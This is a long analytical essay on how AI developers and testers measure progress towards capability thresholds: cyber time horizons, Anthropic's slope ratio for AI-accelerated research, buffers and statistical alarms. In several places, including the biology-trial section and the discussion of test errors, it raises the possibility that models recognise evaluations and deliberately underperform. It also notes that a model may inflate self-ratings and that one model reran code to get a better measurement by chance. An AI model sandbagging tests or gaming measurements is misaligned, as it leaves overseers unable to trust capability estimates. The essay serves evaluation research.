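Both measures so far are general, but capability thresholds concern particular dangers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, applies the time-horizon method to hacking. Its "narrow" suite consists of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find hidden text. The challenges have four levels of difficulty, from tasks for people without special training to those for experts.

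In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. By February 2026, its estimate at 80% reliability had fallen to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. The new estimate implies growth of 5.9x a year, up from 2.8x. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A fixed limit makes models easier to compare, but the results may understate what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve.

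AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above both the 8-month and the 4.7-month trends. AISI said it was unclear whether this was a new, faster trend, and CyberScoop reported that it could be an isolated jump. This caution is justified because two models released in the same month can show that capability is higher than expected, but showing that it is growing faster also requires results from later dates.

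Results from other cyber tests are less dramatic. *How good is Mythos?* compared the two models with recent trends on several public evaluations, including AISI's. Its pooled results put Mythos Preview about three weeks ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 about six weeks ahead, with upper estimates of 2.6 and 4.8 months. The author calls this a rough check. On AISI's own narrow tasks, the two models looked about two months ahead. Part of the disagreement may come from the units, because a small rise in the success rate near the top of a suite can translate into a much longer time horizon.

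### When models outgrow the tests

A benchmark gives only a lower bound on the capability of a model that answers everything correctly, so two models that both score 100% may be equally capable or years of progress apart. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to reach their ceiling within one to three years.

Epoch's index has no maximum score and can keep rising as long as harder benchmarks are added and some models take both old and new ones. But Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on almost every benchmark would therefore get no index score until Epoch added harder tests, and a developer would most want a score during that period. New benchmarks can also introduce errors. When nearly every model fails a benchmark, there is little information about how hard it is, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably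 overestimates its difficulty. The first model to do well could then appear to have made a bigger jump than it did.

The upper limit of the time horizon is harder to raise, because that requires longer tasks, and timing people on them is slow. METR's January set has 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured the human time for only five of them, and the other times are estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives this as a reason not to take Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours literally. The post's author had expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and Opus 4.6 was already halfway there in February. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that the enlarged set was nearly saturated.

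If a model succeeds on almost all the long tasks, the fitted curve doesn't fall to 50% within the range of the data, and METR must extend it beyond the longest task. For this reason, METR treats results above 16 hours as less reliable. The website Globaia, which cites METR's work from November 2026, still ends the series in April with a horizon of roughly 17 hours.

AISI also runs tests that are longer than its capture-the-flag challenges. In these tests, a model attacks a simulated network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 2. No earlier model had completed the test, so these counts don't show a trend. The number of steps completed is more informative because it records partial progress, such as the 28 steps that Claude Opus 4.6 had already completed in its best attempt. No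 model had succeeded on a harder network, Cooling Tower, by May 2026, and AISI had published no detailed partial results for it, so outsiders could not tell whether models were close.

A lower bound still gives some information about speed for a while. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. If METR can establish only that Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in April 2026, the horizon at least tripled in about 134 days, a doubling time of 85 days or less. If the tests stay the same and the best model of November 2026 also gets "at least 16 hours", the horizon will have at least tripled in a year, and the doubling time could be anything up to 230 days. That range includes both the fastest growth METR has measured and a return to the slower pace of 2019 to 2025.

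## When is the speed of progress itself the threshold, and what did the first alarm show?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have a capability threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's is partly a threshold on speed itself, which the company counts as met if AI doubles the pace of progress. In April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published its first measurement of how much its own progress had sped up, a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3. It judged that AI had not caused a doubling and that it had not reached the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold.

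### Thresholds set as a rate

OpenAI's framework has a Critical level for AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's threshold compares the pace of progress with its historical rate, and Google tests for it with RE-Bench. A high RE-Bench score is a reason to worry, but it can't show whether research at Google has got faster.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined its AI R&D-5 threshold as "the ability to cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic would count the threshold as met if it observed or projected that the effective compute of the world's most capable model would grow as much in one year as it did in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. It put the average at 35x a year, so two years of growth would be 1,225x, which Anthropic rounded to "~1000x".

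The rounding lowers the threshold by only about three weeks of normal progress. Uncertainty in the 35x figure matters more, because one of its three factors, the 3x a year for post-training, is an informal estimate. The same calculation would put the threshold at about 550x if that factor were 2x, and at about 2,200x if it were 4x.

The numerical test in version 2.2 also didn't depend on the cause, so more chips alone could have met it. Anthropic changed this in version 3. The policy now has two routes to the threshold. One is still a level, reached when models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a rate, and the table shows how Anthropic worded it in version 3.1, five days before the Mythos Preview announcement, and revised it in version 3.4.

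| | Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) | Version 3.1 (2 April 2026) | Version 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to double | Growth in the effective compute of the world's most capable model | Progress in aggregate AI capabilities | Progress in aggregate AI capabilities |
| Doubled compared with what | The average for 2018 to early 2024 | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI | That rate, and also the fastest rate Anthropic has observed without such help over at least three model generations |
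| Role of automation | None in the numerical test | Plausibly a substantial cause | Plausibly a substantial cause |
| If the trend continues | No condition | It "could lead to" even greater acceleration | It "seems likely to lead to" even greater acceleration |

Doubling the rate of progress turns growth of 9x a year into 81x. Researchers who become twice as productive do twice the work, but that does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

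Both changes in July made the threshold harder to reach. Suppose progress would have slowed from 9x a year to 3x with human researchers alone, which is half the pace on a log scale, but AI tools kept it at 9x. This could count under version 3.1, because AI doubled the pace from what it would have been, but it does not count under version 3.4, because 9x is no faster than before. Anthropic argued that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress gives no strong reason to expect it.

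That is a fair reading of the purpose, but the revised rule can overlook a company that has come to depend heavily on AI. If whatever slowed the human researchers later went away and AI still doubled the pace, progress would jump from 9x to 81x a year without any model becoming more capable. One clear advantage of the revision is that Anthropic can measure its past rate of progress, while nobody can observe how fast it would have progressed without AI.

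### How Anthropic calculates the slope ratio

By April 2026, Anthropic could no longer use its usual automated research tasks to rule out danger under this threshold, because Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, beat the top human performance thresholds on all of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model therefore introduced a measure of the speed of progress.

Anthropic first scores each model on the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It used about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few models and benchmarks link the two sets of results, so AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

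Anthropic then takes the best-scoring configuration of each Claude model, drops every model that did not set a company record, and plots the remaining scores against time. It picks one model as a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint.

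With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. The early slopes are almost identical, so nearly all of the difference comes from the later slopes, and the period after Opus 4.6 contains only one new model.

A simplified formula explains why the results are so far apart. If the newest model is J points above the old trend, the old trend rises by s points a year, and t years have passed since the breakpoint, then

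slope ratio = 1 + J / (s × t)

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above an old trend of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview came 134 days after Opus 4.5 and 61 days after Opus 4.6, so the formula gives a speedup of 2.2 times with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5 and 3.6 times with it at Opus 4.6. Anthropic's results, which come from a proper fit to earlier scores, differ somewhat but show the same pattern. The jump implies a much larger speedup when it is spread over two months instead of four and a half.

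The ratio also distinguishes a one-time jump from a lasting speedup. If Anthropic's best model a year after Opus 4.6 were still 5.8 points above the old trend, the ratio with that breakpoint would have fallen to 1.4. With a lasting speedup, the ratio would stay high because J would grow with t.

### How solid was the bend?

Anthropic checked the measurement in several ways. It recalculated the scores 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, to get error bars. It removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the ratio changed. It also did a walk-forward analysis, recalculating everything for each past release date using only the data available then. This check matters because a new record-setting model may always look like a break in the trend at first and only later fit the trend.

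Anthropic did not publish the results of the walk-forward analysis, and its statements about the other checks are hard to reconcile. Its description of the method says that removing benchmarks and models confirmed the "relative stability" of the ratio, but its conclusion says that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. Both could be true if the bend appeared in every check but varied in size. In that case, the direction of the bend deserves much more trust than the estimate of its size.

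Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. Most of them were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could help determine its score precisely, and a different reasonable selection could have made the model look more or less exceptional. Anthropic used only the benchmarks it regularly tracks, which avoids choosing them to suit the result, but a company may also improve fastest on the tests it watches most closely.

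Outsiders could not easily check any of this. Anthropic noted that anyone can apply the method to public scores, but it published its own scores only as a chart. The statistical consultant abstatisticalconsulting therefore had to read the values off the chart for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

The public data suggested a smaller jump. At the old rate, 5.8 points is about five months of progress, while the outside estimate on Epoch's index put Mythos Preview only one to two months ahead of trend. The writer Ramez Naam also got a less impressive result when he converted the AECI scores to the public scale, although at least one of his converted scores doesn't match the published one. The measures may disagree because Epoch's trend follows the best model from any company, so if Anthropic had been slightly behind its rivals, part of its leap would have been catching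 up. That would still be a real speedup at Anthropic, whose threshold is about its own research, but it would be less alarming for the field as a whole.

### Did AI cause it?

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It gave four reasons for thinking the bend was not a twofold acceleration caused by AI.

The most direct evidence came from Anthropic's interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify. They confirmed that they had made those advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic said it could substantiate this evidence least in public, because the details are sensitive research. It gave external reviewers more detail but did not report whether the reviewers agreed with the attribution.

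Interviews are better at tracing who had an idea than at measuring how much sooner it worked because an AI model wrote the code, ran the experiments or found the bug. Researchers may also remember their own insight more vividly than the many small tasks they handed to a model. The interviews covered only the gains that Anthropic could identify, so it is unclear how much of the jump those gains explain.

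A second argument drew on a staff survey, in which people estimated that Mythos Preview made them, on average, about 4x as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than 2x, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity uplift of roughly 40x.

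Anthropic did not publish the calculation, but it can be reconstructed from the 40x figure. If progress is proportional to researchers' output raised to some power, with computing power held constant, the exponent has to be about 0.19 for 40x the output to give 2x the progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a 4x uplift would speed up progress by about 1.75x, which implies an exponent of 0.40. Tadepalli's model of Anthropic's research uses 0.55. The table shows how much the result depends on the exponent.

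| Exponent | Progress at 4x uplift | Progress at 6x uplift | Progress at 12x uplift | Uplift needed for 2x progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 (implied by Anthropic) | 1.3x | 1.4x | 1.6x | 40x |
| 0.40 (implied by Greenblatt) | 1.75x | 2.1x | 2.7x | 5.6x |
| 0.55 (Tadepalli) | 2.1x | 2.7x | 3.9x | 3.5x |

With Tadepalli's exponent, Mythos Preview would already have been enough for a doubling. The 4x figure is also uncertain, because it came from an informal, opt-in poll on Anthropic's messaging system with 130 responses, and the company warned that quick reactions to such a question are unlikely to be reliable. People tend to report help with the tasks they gave the model, which are the tasks it does well.

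Later evidence allows a rough test. By autumn 2026, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR's estimates for the year suggest that AI multiplied the pace of progress by between 1.4 and 2. If staff were around six times as productive for much of that time, the true exponent is between Anthropic's and Greenblatt's. If so, Anthropic was right in April that AI had not yet doubled its pace, but greatly overestimated how far off a doubling was.

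Anthropic's remaining two arguments are weaker. One is that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models, so even if AI caused a bend, Mythos Preview would not be responsible. This is correct, but the threshold in version 3.1 concerns the pace of progress, whichever model causes it. If Opus 4.6 had doubled that pace, Anthropic would still have met the threshold. The argument also shows a weakness of the slope ratio, which can't measure a model's effect on research until the models it helped build are finished.

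Anthropic investigated several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution turned out to be real but smaller than staff first thought, often because the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that it had followed up only positive claims, so it would not have investigated any contribution that staff failed to notice.

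Anthropic relied mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer rather than on the slope ratio. After talking with employees and watching their work, the officer concluded that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing senior researchers. Anthropic illustrated this with some of the model's failures. When asked to speed up a piece of code, the model ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished, mostly rerunning identical code to get a better measurement by chance. In another session, it confidently gave two contradictory answers to a technical question that a single test could have settled, and both were wrong.

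Outside testing gave more mixed results. On an unpublished machine-learning problem, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Testers estimated that this would take an experienced engineer between several days and a week. But the model judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. The problem also gave quick, clear feedback, which most research doesn't.

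### Back on the line

Opus 4.7 came nine days after Mythos Preview and scored 1.0 point above the old trend, within the error bars. The commentator thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was a bigger model. If so, the jump was a one-off gain from a larger model, and the underlying pace had not changed.

This explanation has the advantage of not depending on confidential interviews, but it doesn't fit well with Anthropic's own, which traced the gains to research advances by people. An advance that worked for models of every size should have improved Opus 4.7 too, unless it came too late to be included. Perhaps the advance helped only very large models. Or Opus 4.7 may have learned from Mythos Preview's outputs and might have been below the trend without them. One model on the trend line is weak evidence that nothing had changed.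 Mythos Preview had been in internal use only since 24 February, which left little time for it to speed up work on a model released in mid-April.

Opus 4.7 also couldn't bring the slope ratio down, because Anthropic counts only models that set a new record and Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview. The same was true of Opus 4.8. R&D World, citing the Opus 4.8 system card, gives AECI scores of 154.1 for Opus 4.7, 155.5 for Opus 4.8 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview. Counting only records makes sense for tracking the best available capability, but after one exceptional model, the alarm stays at its last reading until another model scores higher, even if the models in between are ordinary.

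In July, Anthropic again reported an AECI trajectory, in the system card for Claude Opus 5, and concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for acceleration caused by AI. The estimates then began to climb. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a speedup of at least 1.5x from the Opus 5.5 card in September and about 1.7x from a later card for a Haiku model, the smallest of Anthropic's main sizes. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

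### Who leads the research

A slope ratio cannot show what caused a speedup. In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index to help address that gap. The index tracks the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share was under 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings.

That caveat is serious because a Claude model may overrate Claude's work, and if Anthropic changed the rating model between February and August, that change could explain part of the increase. But only an extremely large error could produce the whole rise, so there probably was an increase even if the 26% figure is wrong.

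The speedup AI causes differs from the share of work it leads. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at the same speed as before, the research would take 74% as long, a speedup of 1.35x. Doubling the speed in this way alone would require Claude to do 50% of the work. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, because the work it leads takes time and may matter less.

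The gap between activity and progress is even wider for other measures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. In April, the company had estimated that a 4x gain in productivity meant less than a 2x gain in progress. A growth-rate alarm based on lines of code would have gone off long before research sped up by nearly that much.

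### The second reading

On 5 November, METR reported a 1.9x speedup since October 2025, a much firmer measurement than the one in April. METR also used AECI scores, and its 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI and found that AI's contribution had grown over time. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the trend.

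METR had access to three internal models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, and their scores suggested that progress had sped up. thezvi concedes that the public models alone supported a reasonable case that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Epoch's public index showed an almost unchanged rate from August 2025 to June 2026. If a company withholds its best models for months, a growth-rate alarm based on released models will go off late.

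In April, Anthropic got 1.86 with the break at Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. METR got 1.9 with a starting point about a month earlier and seven more months of data. The 4.3 from the shorter window is well outside METR's interval. The April alarm was therefore about right at the lower end of its range, and Opus 4.7's return to the trend turned out to be misleading.

Anthropic may still have been right about the cause. People may have produced the first part of the acceleration, through new ideas and a larger model, and AI the later part. That would fit METR's finding that AI's contribution was growing, but one cause would have had to take over from the other with hardly any change in the overall rate, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence. Alternatively, AI may already have been contributing more in the spring than the interviews suggested. METR found that much of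 the evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and outsiders can't settle the question because of the redactions.

METR's own team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, and Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. These expectations make it less likely that the investigators simply found what they were looking for. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work, as quoted by ETV Bharat.

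Zinner describes how Anthropic's formal position then changed quickly. In an earlier amendment to its share prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing its overall pace and what it expected from future models.

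The last two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling. A rate of progress describes a company's work over a period, so a developer can cross a speed threshold without being able to identify a model that crossed it. But most safeguards, such as limits on who may use a model or protection for its weights, apply to particular models.

### What the alarm changed

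The April reading did not trigger any automatic restriction. Anthropic did limit Mythos Preview to a small group of partners, but it did so because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the limit. It also held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely, the first time it had done so. Anthropic decided on the review weeks before the slope ratio was published, because of early signs during training that the model would be very capable.

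The alarm did force Anthropic to argue what had caused the bend in the trend, because it could no longer point to steady progress to rule out acceleration by AI. It also lowered its stated confidence. It promised to keep watching the trend and continued to report the AECI in later system cards. Without those reports, outsiders would have found the autumn climb much harder to notice.

McCandlish wrote that Anthropic and METR had begun the process behind the November report earlier in the year because they expected further acceleration. He did not say whether the slope ratio prompted it. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace, with an account of where it stood against its policy and new steps on safety and security.

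Seven months passed between the alarm and the announcement that Anthropic had met the threshold. For most of that time, the company's published view was that the bend had a harmless explanation. That may have been correct for Mythos Preview, but it explained only past progress, and Anthropic said in the same system card that it did not know whether the trend would continue. Given a plausible explanation, a developer could hold off on restrictions but still start work on the safeguards, because a speedup that people caused also brings the next model sooner.

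## Do speed and headroom add warning that a level alone lacks?

A developer that finds its model below a capability threshold still doesn't know how long it has before a model crosses. To estimate that, it needs both the headroom and the speed at which its models are using it up:

lead time = headroom / speed

Both have to be in the same units, such as doublings of a time horizon or points on Epoch's index.

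Suppose a cyber threshold corresponds to a time horizon of 16 hours and the best model has reached 2 hours, three doublings short. The lead time is 24 months at the 8-month doubling time that AISI estimated in November 2025, but 14 months at the 4.7-month doubling time it estimated in February 2026. The model and the threshold are the same in both cases, so a developer that watched only the level would not notice that it had lost ten months of lead time.

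The formula assumes a constant speed. If growth starts at one doubling every 8 months and the pace itself doubles each year, models cover the three doublings in 15 months instead of 24. Lead times based on the current speed are therefore too long if AI is accelerating AI research.

### How large the buffer has to be

Suppose a developer tests every T months, needs R months to respond to an alarm, and sees capability grow by v each month. In the worst case, one test finds the model just short of the alert threshold. By the next test, the model has used up v × T of the safety buffer B, and the rest will last B/v − T months. For that to be at least R months, the buffer has to satisfy

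B ≥ v × (T + R)

The response time includes analysing the results, agreeing on a plan and building the safeguards. With tests every six months and a nine-month response, the buffer has to cover 15 months of growth. That is 1.9 doublings at the slower cyber pace and 3.2 at the faster one. The model three doublings below the threshold is outside the first buffer but inside the second, so moving to the faster estimate should trigger an alert even though the model's score has not changed.

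Fast releases alone do not show that a developer is unprepared. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between important capability changes with the time needed to assess and respond to them. Even if changes come faster than the developer can assess and respond to them, existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the developer may delay deployment. The size of each change also matters. A developer can release a model every two months and take nine months to respond if its buffer covers the combined eleven months of growth.

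### The worst case under the published rules

The first version of Google DeepMind's framework paired tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute with a sixfold buffer, and tests after every three months of fine-tuning with a three-month buffer. Because each buffer is only as large as the interval between tests, a model tested just outside the buffer could reach the Critical Capability Level by the next test, leaving no lead time.

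Anthropic's original rule, with tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and the same buffer, leaves the 1.5-fold margin calculated earlier. The table converts this margin into months and shows the buffer a developer would need to have nine months left after a fourfold interval. It covers only the compute triggers, although calendar deadlines would often have forced an earlier test.

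| Growth in effective compute per year | Lead time with 6x tests and a 6x buffer | Lead time with 4x tests and a 6x buffer | Buffer needed for nine months with 4x tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x | None | 2.2 months | 21x |
| 35x | None | 1.4 months | 58x |
| 81x | None | 1.1 months | 108x |

The two rules differ much less in the average case. If a model is equally likely to enter the buffer at any point between two tests, measured on a log scale, the typical remaining growth is about 2.4x under Google's rule and 3x under Anthropic's. At 9x growth a year, that leaves 4.9 and 6 months respectively. Google also promised tests that it was confident a model would pass before entering the buffer, so cautious staff might have set the alarm earlier. But neither rule would reliably have given nine months' notice without a pause.

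Outsiders can't repeat this calculation for the current rules. Anthropic no longer states a buffer. Google still refers to one, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the company for not explaining what the buffer is or what determines how often it tests.

### How noisy is a measured speed?

A developer that wants to adjust its buffer to the speed of progress can't measure that speed reliably from two recent models. If each model's score has a standard error of 2 index points, about what Epoch's uncertainty range for Claude Fable 5 implies, and the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. If the models are two months apart, the developer multiplies the difference by six to get a yearly rate, which also multiplies the error by six, to 17 points a year. The usual growth is only about 15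 points a year, so a steady trend could easily look like no growth or growth at twice the usual rate.

A longer window reduces the error but makes the estimate slower to reflect a real change. The table assumes a new record-setting model every two months. The last column shows the rate a developer would measure, ignoring noise, two months after the true pace doubled from 15 points a year to 30.

| Window | Models in the window | Standard error, points per year | Measured rate two months after the doubling |
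|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 | 17 | 30 |
| 4 months | 3 | 8.5 | 22.5 |
| 6 months | 4 | 5.4 | 19.5 |
| 12 months | 7 | 2.3 | 16.6 |

A one-year window gives the developer a precise estimate that barely reflects the doubling. Estimates from a two-month window are right on average, but each one is so imprecise that it is almost useless on its own.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alarm that all companies could share. It would go off if a company's progress was at least five times as fast as its earlier trend for at least three months. The paper tries the calculation on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores read off Anthropic's chart. Progress was 3.3 times as fast as the trend when measured from Opus 4.6, released 61 days earlier, and 2.7 times as fast when measured from Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier.

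With an error of 2 points per model, the 95% range for the shorter comparison is 1.3 to 5.3, even ignoring uncertainty in the old trend. For the longer comparison, it is 1.7 to 3.6. The three-month minimum is therefore sensible, because over two months a fairly ordinary model can look the same as one that should set off the alarm.

Such a high limit allows a lot of progress before the alarm goes off. Three months at five times the normal pace equals 15 months of normal progress, which would use up the 15-month buffer in the earlier example. Anterola and colleagues intend the limit as a minimum for AI-driven research that every company should be willing to accept. It would be a poor early warning for a biological or cyber threshold.

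### Waiting for proof costs lead time

Statisticians who monitor factories have a similar problem. They want to know quickly when a machine has gone out of adjustment, without stopping production for every random variation. One standard tool is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until the total is too large to be likely by chance.

Suppose a developer measures growth every two months. It normally finds 2.5 points and wants to detect a doubling to 5. It subtracts 3.75, halfway between the two, from each reading and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. Readings of 2, 4, 6, 5 and 7 points give totals of 0, 0.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 7. If the limit is 5, the 6-point reading does not set off the alarm, but the fifth reading does.

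The halfway value is the best choice for a speedup of that size because a chart that uses it detects the speedup with the shortest average delay of any chart with the same average time to a false alarm (Bourazas, 2026, in *Statistical Process Control*). *CHASM* (2026), a paper on a newer method, describes these two averages as the usual way to judge a detector. A good detector runs for a long time without a false alarm and reacts soon after a real change.

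The developer still has to choose the limit. The table uses a standard approximation and assumes that readings vary independently around their average with a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

| Limit, in index points | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after the pace doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 years | 5 months |
| 5 | 6.5 years | 9 months |
| 7.5 | 20 years | 13 months |
| 10 | 56 years | 17 months |

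Actual times vary widely around the averages. In an example from SigmaXL, a maker of statistical software, a chart runs for 370 readings on average before a false alarm, but half the time the false alarm comes within 255. The table also somewhat overstates the effect of measurement error. Two neighbouring growth readings share a model, so an error in measuring that model that makes one reading too high makes the next too low, and the errors partly cancel in the running total.

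The detector that Ho and colleagues simulated was much faster but often raised false alarms. It also drew on dozens of simulated models a year, while a single company may set only a few records. Noise affected detection time most. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average, while the size of the speedup made little difference. They call their method fairly ad hoc and suggest borrowing from sequential testing, which includes CUSUM.

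Because of the delay, a speed alarm is most useful while models are still far from the threshold. Suppose the developer needs nine months to respond, tests every two months, and has set its buffer for growth of 15 points a year, which makes the buffer 13.75 points. If the pace doubles, an alert based on the level will leave 3.5 to 5.5 months to respond, depending on when the model crosses the alert threshold.

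A CUSUM alarm with a limit of 5 goes off about nine months after the pace doubles. If the best model was 60 points below the capability threshold at the time of the doubling, the developer still has 15 months left, which is enough. If it was only 30 points below, the developer has 3 months left, and the ordinary alert will already have gone off.

A developer could act on speed before an alarm goes off by sizing its buffer for the upper end of the plausible range of growth rates. With a year of data, a measured rate of 15 points a year is compatible with a true rate of about 19.5, so the buffer would be about 18 points instead of 13.75. On the normal trend, the alert would come a little over three months earlier. The larger buffer would protect against a moderate speedup that no detector could yet confirm, but not against a doubling of the rate.

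### Which test errors cancel?

If a test underestimates every model by the same amount, the error cancels when a developer subtracts one score from another. The measured speed is therefore correct, but the measured headroom is too large. If the underestimate varies between models, both measurements are wrong.

In the table, true growth is 15 points a year and the latest model appears to be 30 points below the threshold. The rows differ only in how much the tests underestimated the models a year ago and how much they underestimate them now.

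| Underestimate a year ago and now | Measured growth, points per year | True headroom | Estimated lead time | True lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points, then 10 | 15 | 20 points | 24 months | 16 months |
| 10 points, then 4 | 21 | 26 points | 17 months | 21 months |
| 4 points, then 10 | 9 | 20 points | 40 months | 16 months |

In the middle row, testers improve their elicitation. Growth looks too fast, but headroom still looks too large, so the two errors partly cancel and the developer prepares a little early. In the last row, the tests miss more of each new model's ability. This can happen if a test is nearly at its ceiling, if the newest models benefit most from tools the testers did not provide, or if models increasingly recognise tests and underperform. Both errors lengthen the estimated lead time, and the developer believes it has more than three years when it has sixteen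 months.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, give a mathematical account of how such an error can grow. They arrange tests on a scale of danger and estimate a model's danger from the most severe test it passes. Each part of the scale has a sensitivity r, which is higher where the tests are better at detecting that level of ability. If r is constant, the probability that the tests have detected a crossing once the model is d points past the threshold is

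1 − e^(−r × d)

On average, the estimate falls short of the model's true level by 1/r. With r = 0.2 per point, the shortfall is 5 points, or four months at normal growth, and a model 5 points past the threshold has a 37% chance of going undetected. If r is constant, so is the shortfall, and the measured speed is right. If the tests for more severe dangers are only half as sensitive, the shortfall grows to 10 points as models enter that part of the scale, so progress appears to slow when it hasn't.

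To prevent this, Bova and colleagues recommend spending on tests near the current frontier, which track progress, and on tests for more severe dangers, which limit how late a developer can detect a crossing. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly recommends testing both at the dangerous level and within a margin of it. A developer that has only the dangerous-level test will see repeated failures and be unable to measure how fast its models are approaching that level.

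Anthropic's biology trials show how easily such estimates can mislead. The trials compared the scores of protocols that experts wrote with and without a model's help. Anterola and colleagues list improvements of 1.82x for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and 1.97x for Opus 4.5 in November, against a signal level of 2x. At that rate, the improvement would have reached 2x in just over a month. Instead, Anthropic judged Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, so the rise and fall may both have been noise. Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the trial and deliberately underperformed, in which case the headroom was smaller than it looked.

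### When an ability appears suddenly

Dividing headroom by speed gives a useful lead time only if capability rises fairly smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues described abilities that larger models had but smaller ones lacked, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. If dangerous abilities appear this way, a developer might see no progress towards a threshold until a model crosses it.

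Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. For example, suppose a model must get all 32 steps of a task right. If its success rate on each step rises from 80% to 90%, its chance of completing the task rises from 0.1% to 3%. At 95% per step, the chance is 19%, and at 99% it is 72%. Someone who counted only completed tasks would see almost no progress and then a leap, even though the model's success rate on single steps had improved steadily.

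This is a good reason to report partial progress, but the leap is still real. An attacker needs every step to work, so the harm can arrive as suddenly as the all-or-nothing score rises. Steady improvement on single steps gives warning only if somebody measures it and knows roughly what success rate an attack requires.

Later research supports parts of both positions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even under smooth scoring. A developer tracking loss could know precisely how fast it is falling but not how much headroom remains, because the developer can't tell in advance where that value lies. Ho and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that forecasting from a benchmark is hardest before scores reach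 the steep part of the curve.

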